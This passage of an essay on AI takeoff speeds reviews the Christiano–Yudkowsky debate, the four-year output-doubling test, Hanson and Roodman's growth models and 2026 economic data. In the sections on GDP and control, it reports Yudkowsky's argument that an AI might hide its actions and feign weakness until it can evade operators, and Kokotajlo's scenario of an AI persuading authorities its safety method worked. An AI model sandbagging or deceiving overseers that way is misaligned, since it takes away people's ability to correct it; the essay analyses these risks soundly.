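Christiano's first premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Most technologies develop this way, because a worse version is easier to make. His second premise is that the slightly worse AI would produce almost as much economic growth and military power. If both are true, the strongest AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano guessed that AI capable of driving economic growth of about 50 per cent a year would come some years before AI capable of driving 100 per cent.

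In Christiano's view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect on the world earlier. In the fast takeoff he described, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent, and whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, gains a decisive advantage over everybody else.

Three years later, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objected that the large effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to come later, so the large effects may also come at a later date.

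His more serious objection was to the second premise. An earlier technology may contain 95 per cent of the ideas in a later one but have far less than 10 per cent of its effect. He asked which earlier company had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and which digital currency preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Those two examples are weaker than they look, because a company's market value shows which firm won a market, whereas Christiano's premise is about what a technology adds to the world's total. One firm can take nearly all the customers while the industry grows smoothly. Yudkowsky's example from biology avoids this problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing laboratory methods, but the first AlphaFold did not, even though it already contained much of the technology.

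Christiano's reason for the second premise was partly financial. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half that sum for an AI that could only transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. This argument is persuasive if half the money buys roughly half the usefulness. Yudkowsky denied that it does, so the argument cannot settle their dispute without evidence about how usefulness rises with spending.

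### The four-year test

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano proposed the four-year test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern over longer periods, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling, and so on.

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, every growing economy would pass the test, since output at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

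For a hyperbolic curve, the test depends only on the growth exponent, B. Each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next, so the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^B years, which is four years or less whenever B is 2 or less. Kremer's estimates of B for population would put that doubling at roughly two to three years. If output resumed its old acceleration with an exponent near those values, the takeoff would count as slow.

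At the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether history had ever failed a general form of the test. He looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years, n, without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less. His figures, most of them De Long's, contain two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
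- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no recorded doubling in 24,000 years or less before that. At the pace just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

Both cases fall around the spread of farming. The industrial revolution passes the test. A third candidate, the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, also passes, because output had already doubled during the 1,200 years up to AD 1200. The doubling after 1300 followed two centuries of decline, so part of it was recovery.

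The two failures depend on the poorest figures in the record, where estimates are thousands of years apart and could easily miss a shorter doubling. Even so, the failures weaken the claim that growth has always accelerated gradually, and the only transition missing from Christiano's list seems to fail his test.

### A fast new sector

To illustrate the test with numbers, suppose that the existing economy doubles every 20 years, about the recent pace in Roodman's series, and a tiny new sector of AI and robots doubles every d years. Total output is the sum of the two.

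At the start of the first year in which output doubles, call the size of the old economy 1 and the size of the new sector r. In that year the old economy grows by a factor of a = 2^(1/20), or 1.035, and the new sector by a factor of b = 2^(1/d). Output doubles when

a + r × b = 2 × (1 + r), so that r = (2 − a) / (b − 2)

Four years earlier, output was a^(−4) + r × b^(−4). The economy passes the test if 1 + r is at least twice that amount.

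If the new sector doubles every six months, b is 4 and r is 0.48, so output at the start of the doubling year is 1.48. Four years earlier, the old economy stood at 0.87 and the new sector at 0.002. Output grew only 1.7-fold in those four years, less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

| New sector doubles every | Its share of output four years before the doubling year | Growth of output over those four years | Result |
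|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 per cent | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 7 months | 0.7 per cent | 2.0-fold | on the line |
| 6 months | 0.2 per cent | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 1 month | practically nothing | 1.15-fold | fast |

The result reverses at a doubling time of almost exactly seven months. The sector's starting size makes no difference, because a smaller start only delays the whole sequence.

Total output follows a smooth curve in all of these economies, even when the new sector doubles every month. A takeoff can therefore be continuous in the mathematical sense and still be fast by Christiano's definition. His premises require weaker AI to be useful several years before the strongest AI, which is a stronger condition than smoothness.

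The eight-year version of the test can also give a different answer from the four-year version for the same economy. If one sector doubles every nine months, output grows only 1.6-fold in the eight years before the first two-year doubling, so the economy passes the four-year test but fails the eight-year one. The two versions always agree when growth is hyperbolic.

### Hanson's next mode

Hanson's preferred forecast from 2000 is a harder case, because it combines extremely fast growth with a very gradual transition. The economy doubles every 6.3 years in the old mode and every 2.3 weeks in the new one. His formula raises the old mode, x, and the new mode, y, to the transition power a before adding them, and a is 0.094, the same value as for the rise of industry.

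The calculation is the same as before, except that each mode's yearly growth factor is first raised to the power 0.094. The old mode's factor becomes 1.010, the new mode's 4.385, and a doubling of output becomes a rise of 2^0.094, or 1.067. Writing r now for y^a / x^a at the start of the first doubling year,

r = (1.067 − 1.010) / (4.385 − 1.067) = 0.017

Four years earlier, x^a was about 4 per cent lower and y^a was close to zero, which converts to 1.86-fold growth in output over the four years. Hanson's economy therefore narrowly fails the test. Output would grow about tenfold in the year after the first one-year doubling.

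If output in the new mode doubled every three weeks instead of every 2.3 weeks, it would grow 2.07-fold in the preceding four years, and the takeoff would count as slow. Output would still grow more than fivefold in the year after the first doubling. Hanson never claimed to know the next doubling time to within a few days, so his model does not establish whether the takeoff would be slow or fast.

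Much of the near-pass comes from his projection for the old mode, which alone would raise output 1.55-fold in four years. If the old mode doubled every 20 years instead, output would grow only 1.41-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which clearly fails the test. So someone could accept Hanson's view that growth would spread across the whole world and still expect what Christiano calls a fast takeoff, because the test doesn't depend on how widely growth is spread.

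### Replies to the arguments for a jump

Most of *Takeoff speeds* discusses reasons AI might break the usual pattern. Christiano thought the best reason was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans build cities and nuclear reactors. If AI developed similarly, it would be nearly useless until a small improvement made it enormously powerful.

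He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change very suddenly as a by-product. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so it should improve steadily. A machine with a brain as simple as a chimpanzee's, but designed from the start to do science or run a business, would be very different from a chimpanzee.

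Yudkowsky answered that the example still reveals something about what kinds of minds are possible. The same abilities that let our ancestors chip hand-axes and outwit each other turned out to be enough for nuclear physics, although evolution hadn't selected for that. A small change in design can therefore produce a huge range of skills at once. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy as a forecast, because the selection pressures are different, but it doesn't show that useful abilities have to arrive one at a time. He relies on the record of other technologies for that claim.

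Christiano used that record to argue against a "secret sauce", a single insight that turns a mediocre AI into a powerful one. He argued that such insights are uncommon in the history of technology and that AI applications in particular had depended relatively little on them. He asked for standard counterexamples. Yudkowsky offered several, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the previous trend in computer Go.

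In the 2021 exchange, Christiano explained why he expected less of this from AGI. He argued that progress is easiest where people have spent little money, so a large, well-funded team can leap ahead in a neglected field such as computer Go. By the time AI is close to transforming the economy, he expected developers to be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars, and few large advances would still be cheap. This is a reasonable explanation of why progress jumps in some fields and not others, but it also makes his argument weaker if powerful AI arrives before such an industry exists. He said that he would not have much confidence in his forecast if the most extreme changes came as early as 2025.

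Another argument for a sudden takeoff concerns universality, the ability to learn any intellectual task given enough time. Humans may have crossed a threshold to universality that chimpanzees did not, and AI might suddenly cross it too. Christiano replied that if universality is so useful, developers will accept slower speeds or higher costs to get it as early as possible. The first universal systems would then be slow and weak, and AI would pass the threshold long before it transformed anything. He suspected that people could already build universal systems in 2018 but had not bothered because the systems would perform so badly.

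Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be weaker than a person, but he pointed out that it might become dangerous in far less than four years if a laboratory then gave it a hundred times more computing power. Christiano's reply explains why AI might cross the universality threshold without an immediate dramatic effect, but his case for continuous takeoff also has to assume that abilities grow slowly enough afterward.

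Christiano's reply on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, has the same form as his main argument. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work that way and returned to his example of a nuclear reactor, where a small change in k, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

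The two outcomes eventually differ greatly, but just above the threshold, growth per cycle is slow. At a growth factor of 1.001 per cycle, doubling takes about 693 cycles, which is about 13 years if a cycle of AI improvement lasts a week and under 12 hours if it lasts a minute. The reactor example therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if cycles are short or each improvement quickly raises the return on the next.

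Christiano thought people could estimate the length of the cycle from how research already happens. He expected that at some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. He suggested that the pace might double again after another six months, and again three months after that. He saw no reason why AI would already be doubling its abilities every ten seconds when it overtook human researchers. AI's contribution would be growing while theirs stayed steady, so it should overtake theirs at about the time the two were progressing at the same speed.

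### How rare sudden jumps are

Christiano concluded that each argument for a jump was compatible with continuous, accelerating growth. Yudkowsky complained that one could write the same kind of essay in reverse, treating fast takeoff as the default and listing reasons why the arguments for slow takeoff might fail. The complaint is fair unless there is independent evidence about how often technologies jump.

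AI Impacts had published such evidence one day before Christiano's essay, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The paper defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The discontinuity's size is the number of years of ordinary progress that would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for example, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007.

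Jumps of more than ten years seemed to be rare. The group had confirmed about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely ones. It excluded measures that had been at zero, because the first unit of any product would then count as an infinite jump. The search was unfinished, so the group was making an informed judgement about rarity, not measuring a rate.

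AI Impacts then examined eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open. Several of the arguments overlap with those Christiano discussed. On the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, the group added that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the sharing of inventions.

It also considered the ease of copying software, which might let one AGI become millions almost overnight. But nearly every product is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. Copying a new audio player onto many computers changes little, because each copy replaces a slightly worse one. Cheap copying would not create a jump, though it can enlarge one that has already happened for other reasons.

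The part of the review most useful for Christiano's second premise deals with thresholds in value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who foresaw this would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but the better gun would also have a much higher price, so value for money would rise smoothly. Nuclear weapons, which Christiano regarded as the biggest exception to his historical pattern, partly fit this account because explosive power per kilogram leapt but destruction per dollar did not obviously do so. The argument depends on developers knowing roughly where the threshold lies. If they discover it only by crossing it, they won't have spent the extra money beforehand, and the value of what they have built can jump along with its performance.

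## Whether a takeoff would be visible in GDP

Christiano measured takeoff by world output because he thought output was a good barometer of AI's other effects, including military ones. For that to work, three things have to be true:

- AI systems become more capable in small steps.
- Each step changes the economy by a roughly matching amount.
- Official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of world product, show the change while people can still act on it.

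A laboratory could improve its AI systems steadily for years but keep them to itself, leaving the economy unchanged. The economy could also change a great deal in ways that statisticians detect late or never.

### Smooth curves and sudden effects

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much people can predict from a smooth curve. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so. Someone looking back can always find a measure on which progress was smooth, but people could not necessarily have used that measure to predict when the large effects would come.

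*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The growth rate is constant, but somebody publishes a minor paper in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, while society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

The essay also reports a dispute about real systems among commenters on the 2021 debate. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could have used that trend to predict the point at which a model would become useful.

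Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark then in use. He said Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Christiano chose his measure afterwards, since he had committed to world output in 2018. But a smooth trend in capability doesn't show that output will grow smoothly too.

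Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in ability might change an AI's behaviour suddenly. Operators would probably catch an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, so it has a reason to wait to act until it is certain it can hide everything. If it also pretends to be weaker while it waits, economic output will grow more slowly than its real abilities would allow.

### Regulation and slow adoption

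Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until a powerful AI killed everyone. He thought a lack of cleverness rarely held the economy back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from getting permission to use it. An AI might be able to drive a car or build a house years before any government allowed it to. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

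Christiano doubted that the whole world would refuse to build things. When Yudkowsky asked where a general AI boom could happen, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He also didn't think the boom needed to reach every workplace. Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, and he imagined that it and its peers might grow to between 10 and 20 per cent. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day became willing.

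Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, reached a similar view of the economy in January 2023 without predicting a catastrophe. He began with Robert Solow's remark of 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity had grown faster between 1995 and 2005, and then slowed again just as smartphones spread. Dourado thought AI might turn out the same way, and he went through the large industries one by one:

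| Industry | What Dourado thought was holding it back |
|---|---|
| Housing | Local rules on land use, and estate agents who still took nearly 6 per cent of most sales |
| Energy | Permits, public opposition and lawsuits |
| Transport | Bans, labour rules and very high construction costs |
| Health | Clinical trials, whose cost had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient |

Dourado was sure AI would disrupt only one industry, media, where anyone may publish. But media is perhaps 2 per cent of world output, so even doubling it would give a one-time increase of only 2 per cent. Dourado recalled watching a jerky online video in 1998 and deciding that the technology would never work. He was wrong, but he thought he would have been right to say that online video would never add much to economic growth.

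Dourado's argument is about how AI capability affects output, and it leaves open how fast AI itself improves. If he is right, AI could become extremely capable with little sign of it in GDP, so GDP would be an unreliable warning. Total growth could also speed up without faster growth in the industries he discusses. A commenter in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calculated that semiconductors alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if the industry grew by 30 per cent a year, or by about 2030 if it doubled every year. In either case the industry would have to become roughly a hundred times larger, and customers would have to keep finding uses for the chips.

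Countries may also be less likely to keep these obstacles when doing so means giving up more growth. A government that forbids a technology that would add half a percentage point to annual growth may never notice the loss, but if it forbids one that lets its neighbours grow by 20 per cent a year, it will fall far behind them within a decade. This favours Christiano's view if AI that can produce such growth exists for several years before anything more dangerous does, which is the point in dispute.

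Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on a bet about whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. The difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only after the world had ended. Christiano thought such growth was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said that if the growth clearly came from AI, it would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true.

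### Losing control before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in late 2020 that output was the wrong thing to watch. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point might come before or after growth speeds up.

He reasoned that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. Each requires certain abilities and follows them after some delay. The two would happen together only if the abilities and delays were similar, and he saw no particular reason why they should be.

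He gave several examples of how control might be lost before the economy sped up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but cheap enough to advise a political faction. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take longer than seizing power. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret, so that the economy gets little from them. An AI with bad aims might be opposed only by a small group of researchers. It could then succeed without conquering anything, by helping to persuade the authorities that the method used to make it safe had worked.

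Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. On his reading, world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not clearly speed up until about 1850.

Christiano answered with population figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50. So an observer of the leading countries in 1700 could have seen that something unusual was happening. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought,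 and that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output.

His general argument still holds despite that concession, because it doesn't depend on the colonial case. Christiano also replied that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could put a new system to work in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but not convincing.

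Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by output. The conditions were whether smaller accidents had given warning, how varied the AI systems were, how well people understood the risk, how many actors shared power, and how strange the world had become. These matter more directly than GDP to anyone trying to prevent a disaster. They are also much harder to measure, as he admitted, and people could still disagree about them afterwards.

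### "Slow" takeoffs that are fast

The terms "slow" and "fast" made these disagreements worse. A "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards, and it may even reach the most powerful AI sooner than a "fast" one, because people use AI to improve AI from early on, while in a "fast" takeoff little of this happens until near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that if the two curves end at the same date, the "slow" one is higher at every point before then.

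Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, complained about the term "slow takeoff" in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more years, and he worried that policymakers would too. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Even if AI progress is smooth, GDP gives a useful warning only if the economy has enough time to respond between the first AI able to transform it and a vastly superhuman one. Suppose the first needs 3 × 10³³ calculations to train and the second needs 10³⁴. Developers who triple the size of their training runs every year would go from one to the other in about a year, leaving the economy almost no time to respond.

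### Christiano's later probabilities

In 2018 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by the four-year test, at about 30 per cent. He repeated that figure in December 2021 and gave the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagined a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. By about 2023 he had raised the first estimate to between 40 and 50 per cent, but his probability for the most abrupt scenarios had kept falling, to below 10 per cent.

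The two changes are compatible because he now put nearly all of his probability of a fast takeoff on cases close to the line between slow and fast. He explained the line with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of what each produces. In this model, the takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about threefold a year, and fast if it grows much faster. He thought AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year.

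He expected other things to slow the takeoff, most importantly that people and AI would probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI would therefore add a good deal to output while it still needed human help. He gave roughly a 30 per cent chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow.

He also noted that the answer might depend on how statisticians measure output. Suppose AI mostly does research on better AI. If statisticians value that research at what it would have cost to pay people to do it, output rises early and the takeoff may count as slow, but if they include only sales to customers, the same takeoff may count as fast. He thought the biggest question was how much money AI would earn before it transformed the world. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, a slow takeoff was very likely.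 If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how investors valued AI's future.

Other forecasters were more confident of a slow takeoff. In early 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one, as defined by the four-year test, at 69 per cent, down about four points since the debate with Yudkowsky.

### Output, revenue and capability in 2026

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world output to grow by 3.1 per cent that year and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expected the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027.

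War in the Middle East partly masks underlying world growth. The IMF estimates that closing the Strait of Hormuz, a main oil route, took about 0.3 percentage points off world growth, even after other suppliers made up some of the loss (Global Times, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). Adding that back to the 3.1 per cent forecast gives 3.4 per cent, still no faster than the year before.

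AI already adds to GDP, mainly through construction and chip-making. A data centre counts as output when a firm builds it, whether or not it later proves useful. IMF economists credited the AI boom with offsetting much of the damage from high oil prices. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that the gains were concentrated in countries that supply the technology. A country's GDP excludes imports, so when an American data centre uses chips made in Asia, their value counts towards Asian output.

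Measured AI capability has grown much faster than world output. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. This is more than 250 times the GPT-4 figure, after about three years in which world output grew by roughly a tenth. The trend is fairly smooth, as Christiano would expect, but METR only introduced this measure in 2025, so Yudkowsky's complaint about measures chosen afterwards applies to it.

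Adoption and revenue lie between these extremes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025. The later figures are less certain:

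| Company | Annualised revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | stated by the company |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | press report |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | unconfirmed: Axios, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | over $65 billion | unconfirmed: Reuters, from one source |

Firms can also use AI heavily without producing much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Dourado and Yudkowsky would expect this pattern, though it comes from a single industry at an early stage.

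Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI's contributions to health or clean energy could matter more to people than its effect on growth. Several extra decades of healthy life would be an enormous gain, but GDP would directly measure little of it.

### Why the four-year test is still open

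If both unconfirmed figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $135 billion a year. World output at current prices is well over $100 trillion, so this is roughly 0.1 per cent of it. A sector that small can grow very fast without visibly changing world output.

Christiano's model gives a rough estimate of how long this could last. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1 per cent the size of the rest of the economy, which grows by 3 per cent a year. The table shows the percentage growth in total output if AI output triples each year and if it grows fivefold each year.

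| Year from the start | AI triples each year | AI grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 44 |
| 5 | 16 | 145 |
| 6 | 37 | – |

When AI triples each year, the takeoff counts as slow, because output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. When AI grows fivefold each year, output grows by only about 50 per cent in the corresponding four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. But growth in the first year differs by only 0.2 percentage points between the two cases. The IMF has revised its estimate of growth in 2025 by that much since January 2026, when its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) put it at 3.3 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end would give first-year growth of 3.0 per cent, which would be just as hard to distinguish from the other two.

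Revenue doesn't settle the question either. If OpenAI's $20 billion was its rate at the end of 2025, the August report implies that revenue grew about threefold a year, and the September report implies more than fivefold. The first rate is on Christiano's line and the second is well past it. Sales are also a poor measure of what AI adds to the economy, because competition can keep a company's income far below the value of its product, as Yudkowsky noted, and some sales only replace spending on older software. Neither growth rate will necessarily last, and even at threefold a year, AI would need about six years to match the rest of the economy.

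The flat output figures are therefore consistent with Christiano's view but don't support it. Spending on AI is better evidence for his view. In 2021 he expected trillions of dollars to flow into AI before the most powerful systems arrived, and Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled this out. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Not all of this is for AI, but it is much closer to what Christiano expected than the spending of 2021 was. If AI revenue also reached the trillions while AI was still plainly weaker than people at most work, Yudkowsky's account of regulation would look wrong.

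Yudkowsky expected AI capabilities to improve rapidly while economic growth stayed normal, and so far that has happened. But Dourado expected much the same without a catastrophe, and the first years of a gradual takeoff would also look like this. Yudkowsky's forecast would be much better supported if AI could do most kinds of intellectual work better than people while world output was still growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year.

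Kokotajlo's argument implies that today's growth figures are not reassuring under any of these outcomes. If control can be lost before growth speeds up, people would still see ordinary growth in the years when they could act to prevent that loss.

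## Whether the historical data show a hyperbola

Christiano's expectation that growth in world output will speed up again rests partly on the assumption that it had been accelerating for thousands of years before it slowed in the late twentieth century. His argument that weaker AI will come first does not depend on ancient statistics. In 2020, Roodman fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to twelve thousand years of world product and found that it matched the record closely. The same year, Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the figures from before the Industrial Revolution are too unreliable to show such a curve. Roodman and Garfinkel then debated the question with Christiano in the comments under Garfinkel's post.

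### Why Roodman added chance

A plain hyperbola gives one path for output and one date when it becomes infinite. It treats plagues and wars as temporary departures from that path. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that halves output also slows the growth that follows, so output should stay below the original path and reach infinity at a later date.

Kremer's regression allowed for random errors in growth, but Roodman showed that it handled them inconsistently. Suppose the model holds for five-year periods, each with its own independent shock. Over ten years, the first shock changes the size of the economy, which changes growth in the second five years. The ten-year errors therefore can't follow the simple pattern that Kremer's method assumes for periods of every length. This problem is serious because the gaps between observations in Roodman's series range from about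 ten years to five thousand.

His solution came from finance, where economists use a branch of mathematics called stochastic calculus to value share options. It treats a changing quantity as the sum of infinitely many tiny steps, each with its own random push. Informally, his equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world product and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay that does not depend on size. He chose a formula for the size of the shocks that let him solve the equation exactly, and he warned that this choice might misjudge how random history really was. On simulated histories with a known B, his estimates typically missed by 0.05, against 0.14 for Kremer's method. Roodman (2020), in *Superexponential*, a revision of the technical paper, called this the first coherent statistical model of the history of world product.

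Roodman also hoped that chance would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

### The fit and its date

Roodman's preferred series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), far above the 0 that exponential growth would give.

Kremer's estimates for population were about twice as high, but the two results are more consistent than they seem. Between 1500 and 2019, population rose about 18-fold and world product about 300-fold, which is close to 18 squared. If output rises as the square of population, then a population growth rate proportional to population (a B of 1) implies an output growth rate proportional to the square root of output (a B of 0.5). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern in De Long's series, with a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

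Roodman ran the fitted equation forward many times, starting from output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one simulated history, but in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. He imagined that in the early case somebody had invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. Solving the equation directly, he found a median date of AD 1527 for infinite output. He also ran 10,000 simulated histories, and the actual record stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. That is a good fit, but some closeness was to be expected because Roodman had used the same record to set the model's parameters.

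Adding randomness to the model did not remove the infinity. Starting from the world product of 2019, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, and a median explosion date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That margin measures how precisely the data determine the median date if the equation is right. It does not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

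B ranges from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on whether the series starts in 10,000 BC or a million BC and whether it has a figure for every year or every ten years after 1950. The two versions that start in a million BC give median dates of 2060 and 2041.

The starting date matters much more to the estimated chance that output would ever take off. With the series from 10,000 BC, the chance that it never does is less than 1 in 100 million. With the series from a million BC and yearly recent figures, it is about 98 per cent, and only one of 99 simulated histories ever escapes decline. Roodman offered two possible explanations. Takeoff may really have been unlikely, and people are here to study it only because it happened. Or the same parameters may be unable to describe the world both before and after the evolution of language. The second explanation seems more plausible, though it implies that the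 rules of growth changed at least once, and it is one of his reasons for starting in 10,000 BC.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures could account for his results. When he lowered all the figures, by nearly two thirds for 10,000 BC and by progressively less for later dates, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. His conclusions therefore hold even if the estimates are generally too high or too low. The check does not cover errors that differ from one date to the next, and those turned out to be the main weakness in the early data.

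### Testing the model one date at a time

A better test fits the model only to data from before a given date, then checks where the actual figure for that date falls among the model's predictions. Roodman ran this test for fourteen dates, and the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the fourteen results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, and a high result at one date would not make a high result at the next more likely.

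The fourteen percentiles are not evenly spread. The chance that three given dates all land above the 90th percentile is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of three in a row anywhere among the fourteen is at most about 1 in 80. The last four percentiles, all since 1990, are low, so recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

The low values weaken the case for the date of 2047. A hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 must be growing in 2019 by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year, but world product was growing by about 3.5 per cent. Roodman's equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, so several decades of slow growth delay the explosion only by leaving the economy smaller. Applying the same exponent to the actual growth rate moves the date to about 2070.

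### Economies with several inputs

A single quantity whose growth depends on its own size is a crude model of an economy, so Roodman also studied models with labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology. The simplest is the toy economy from the start of this history, which he drew on a whiteboard. Its output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 because every input, including technology, grows with output.

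Roodman ran a finer version in 100 million steps of ten minutes each. It begins in something like the Stone Age, with plenty of people but little technology or capital. Population falls for about 500 years, then barely changes. Then output begins to rise, and within a few centuries it goes to infinity. Tiny differences at the start can change the outcome. In one version from his technical paper, population starts at 1, and output explodes if the other three inputs each start at 0.03117 but decays forever if they start at 0.03107.

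In these simulations, a sudden takeoff follows a long quiet period even though the equations stay the same throughout. This matters for the argument about history because, in this model, a slow build-up is enough to produce a takeoff without a special cause at that moment.

Explosion is also possible when ideas get harder to find. With Roodman's illustrative numbers, it remains possible until a doubling of technology cuts the amount that a unit of research spending can add to technology by a factor of 512. He estimated the actual factor at about 8, using work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American research. All this assumes that labour grows when output does.

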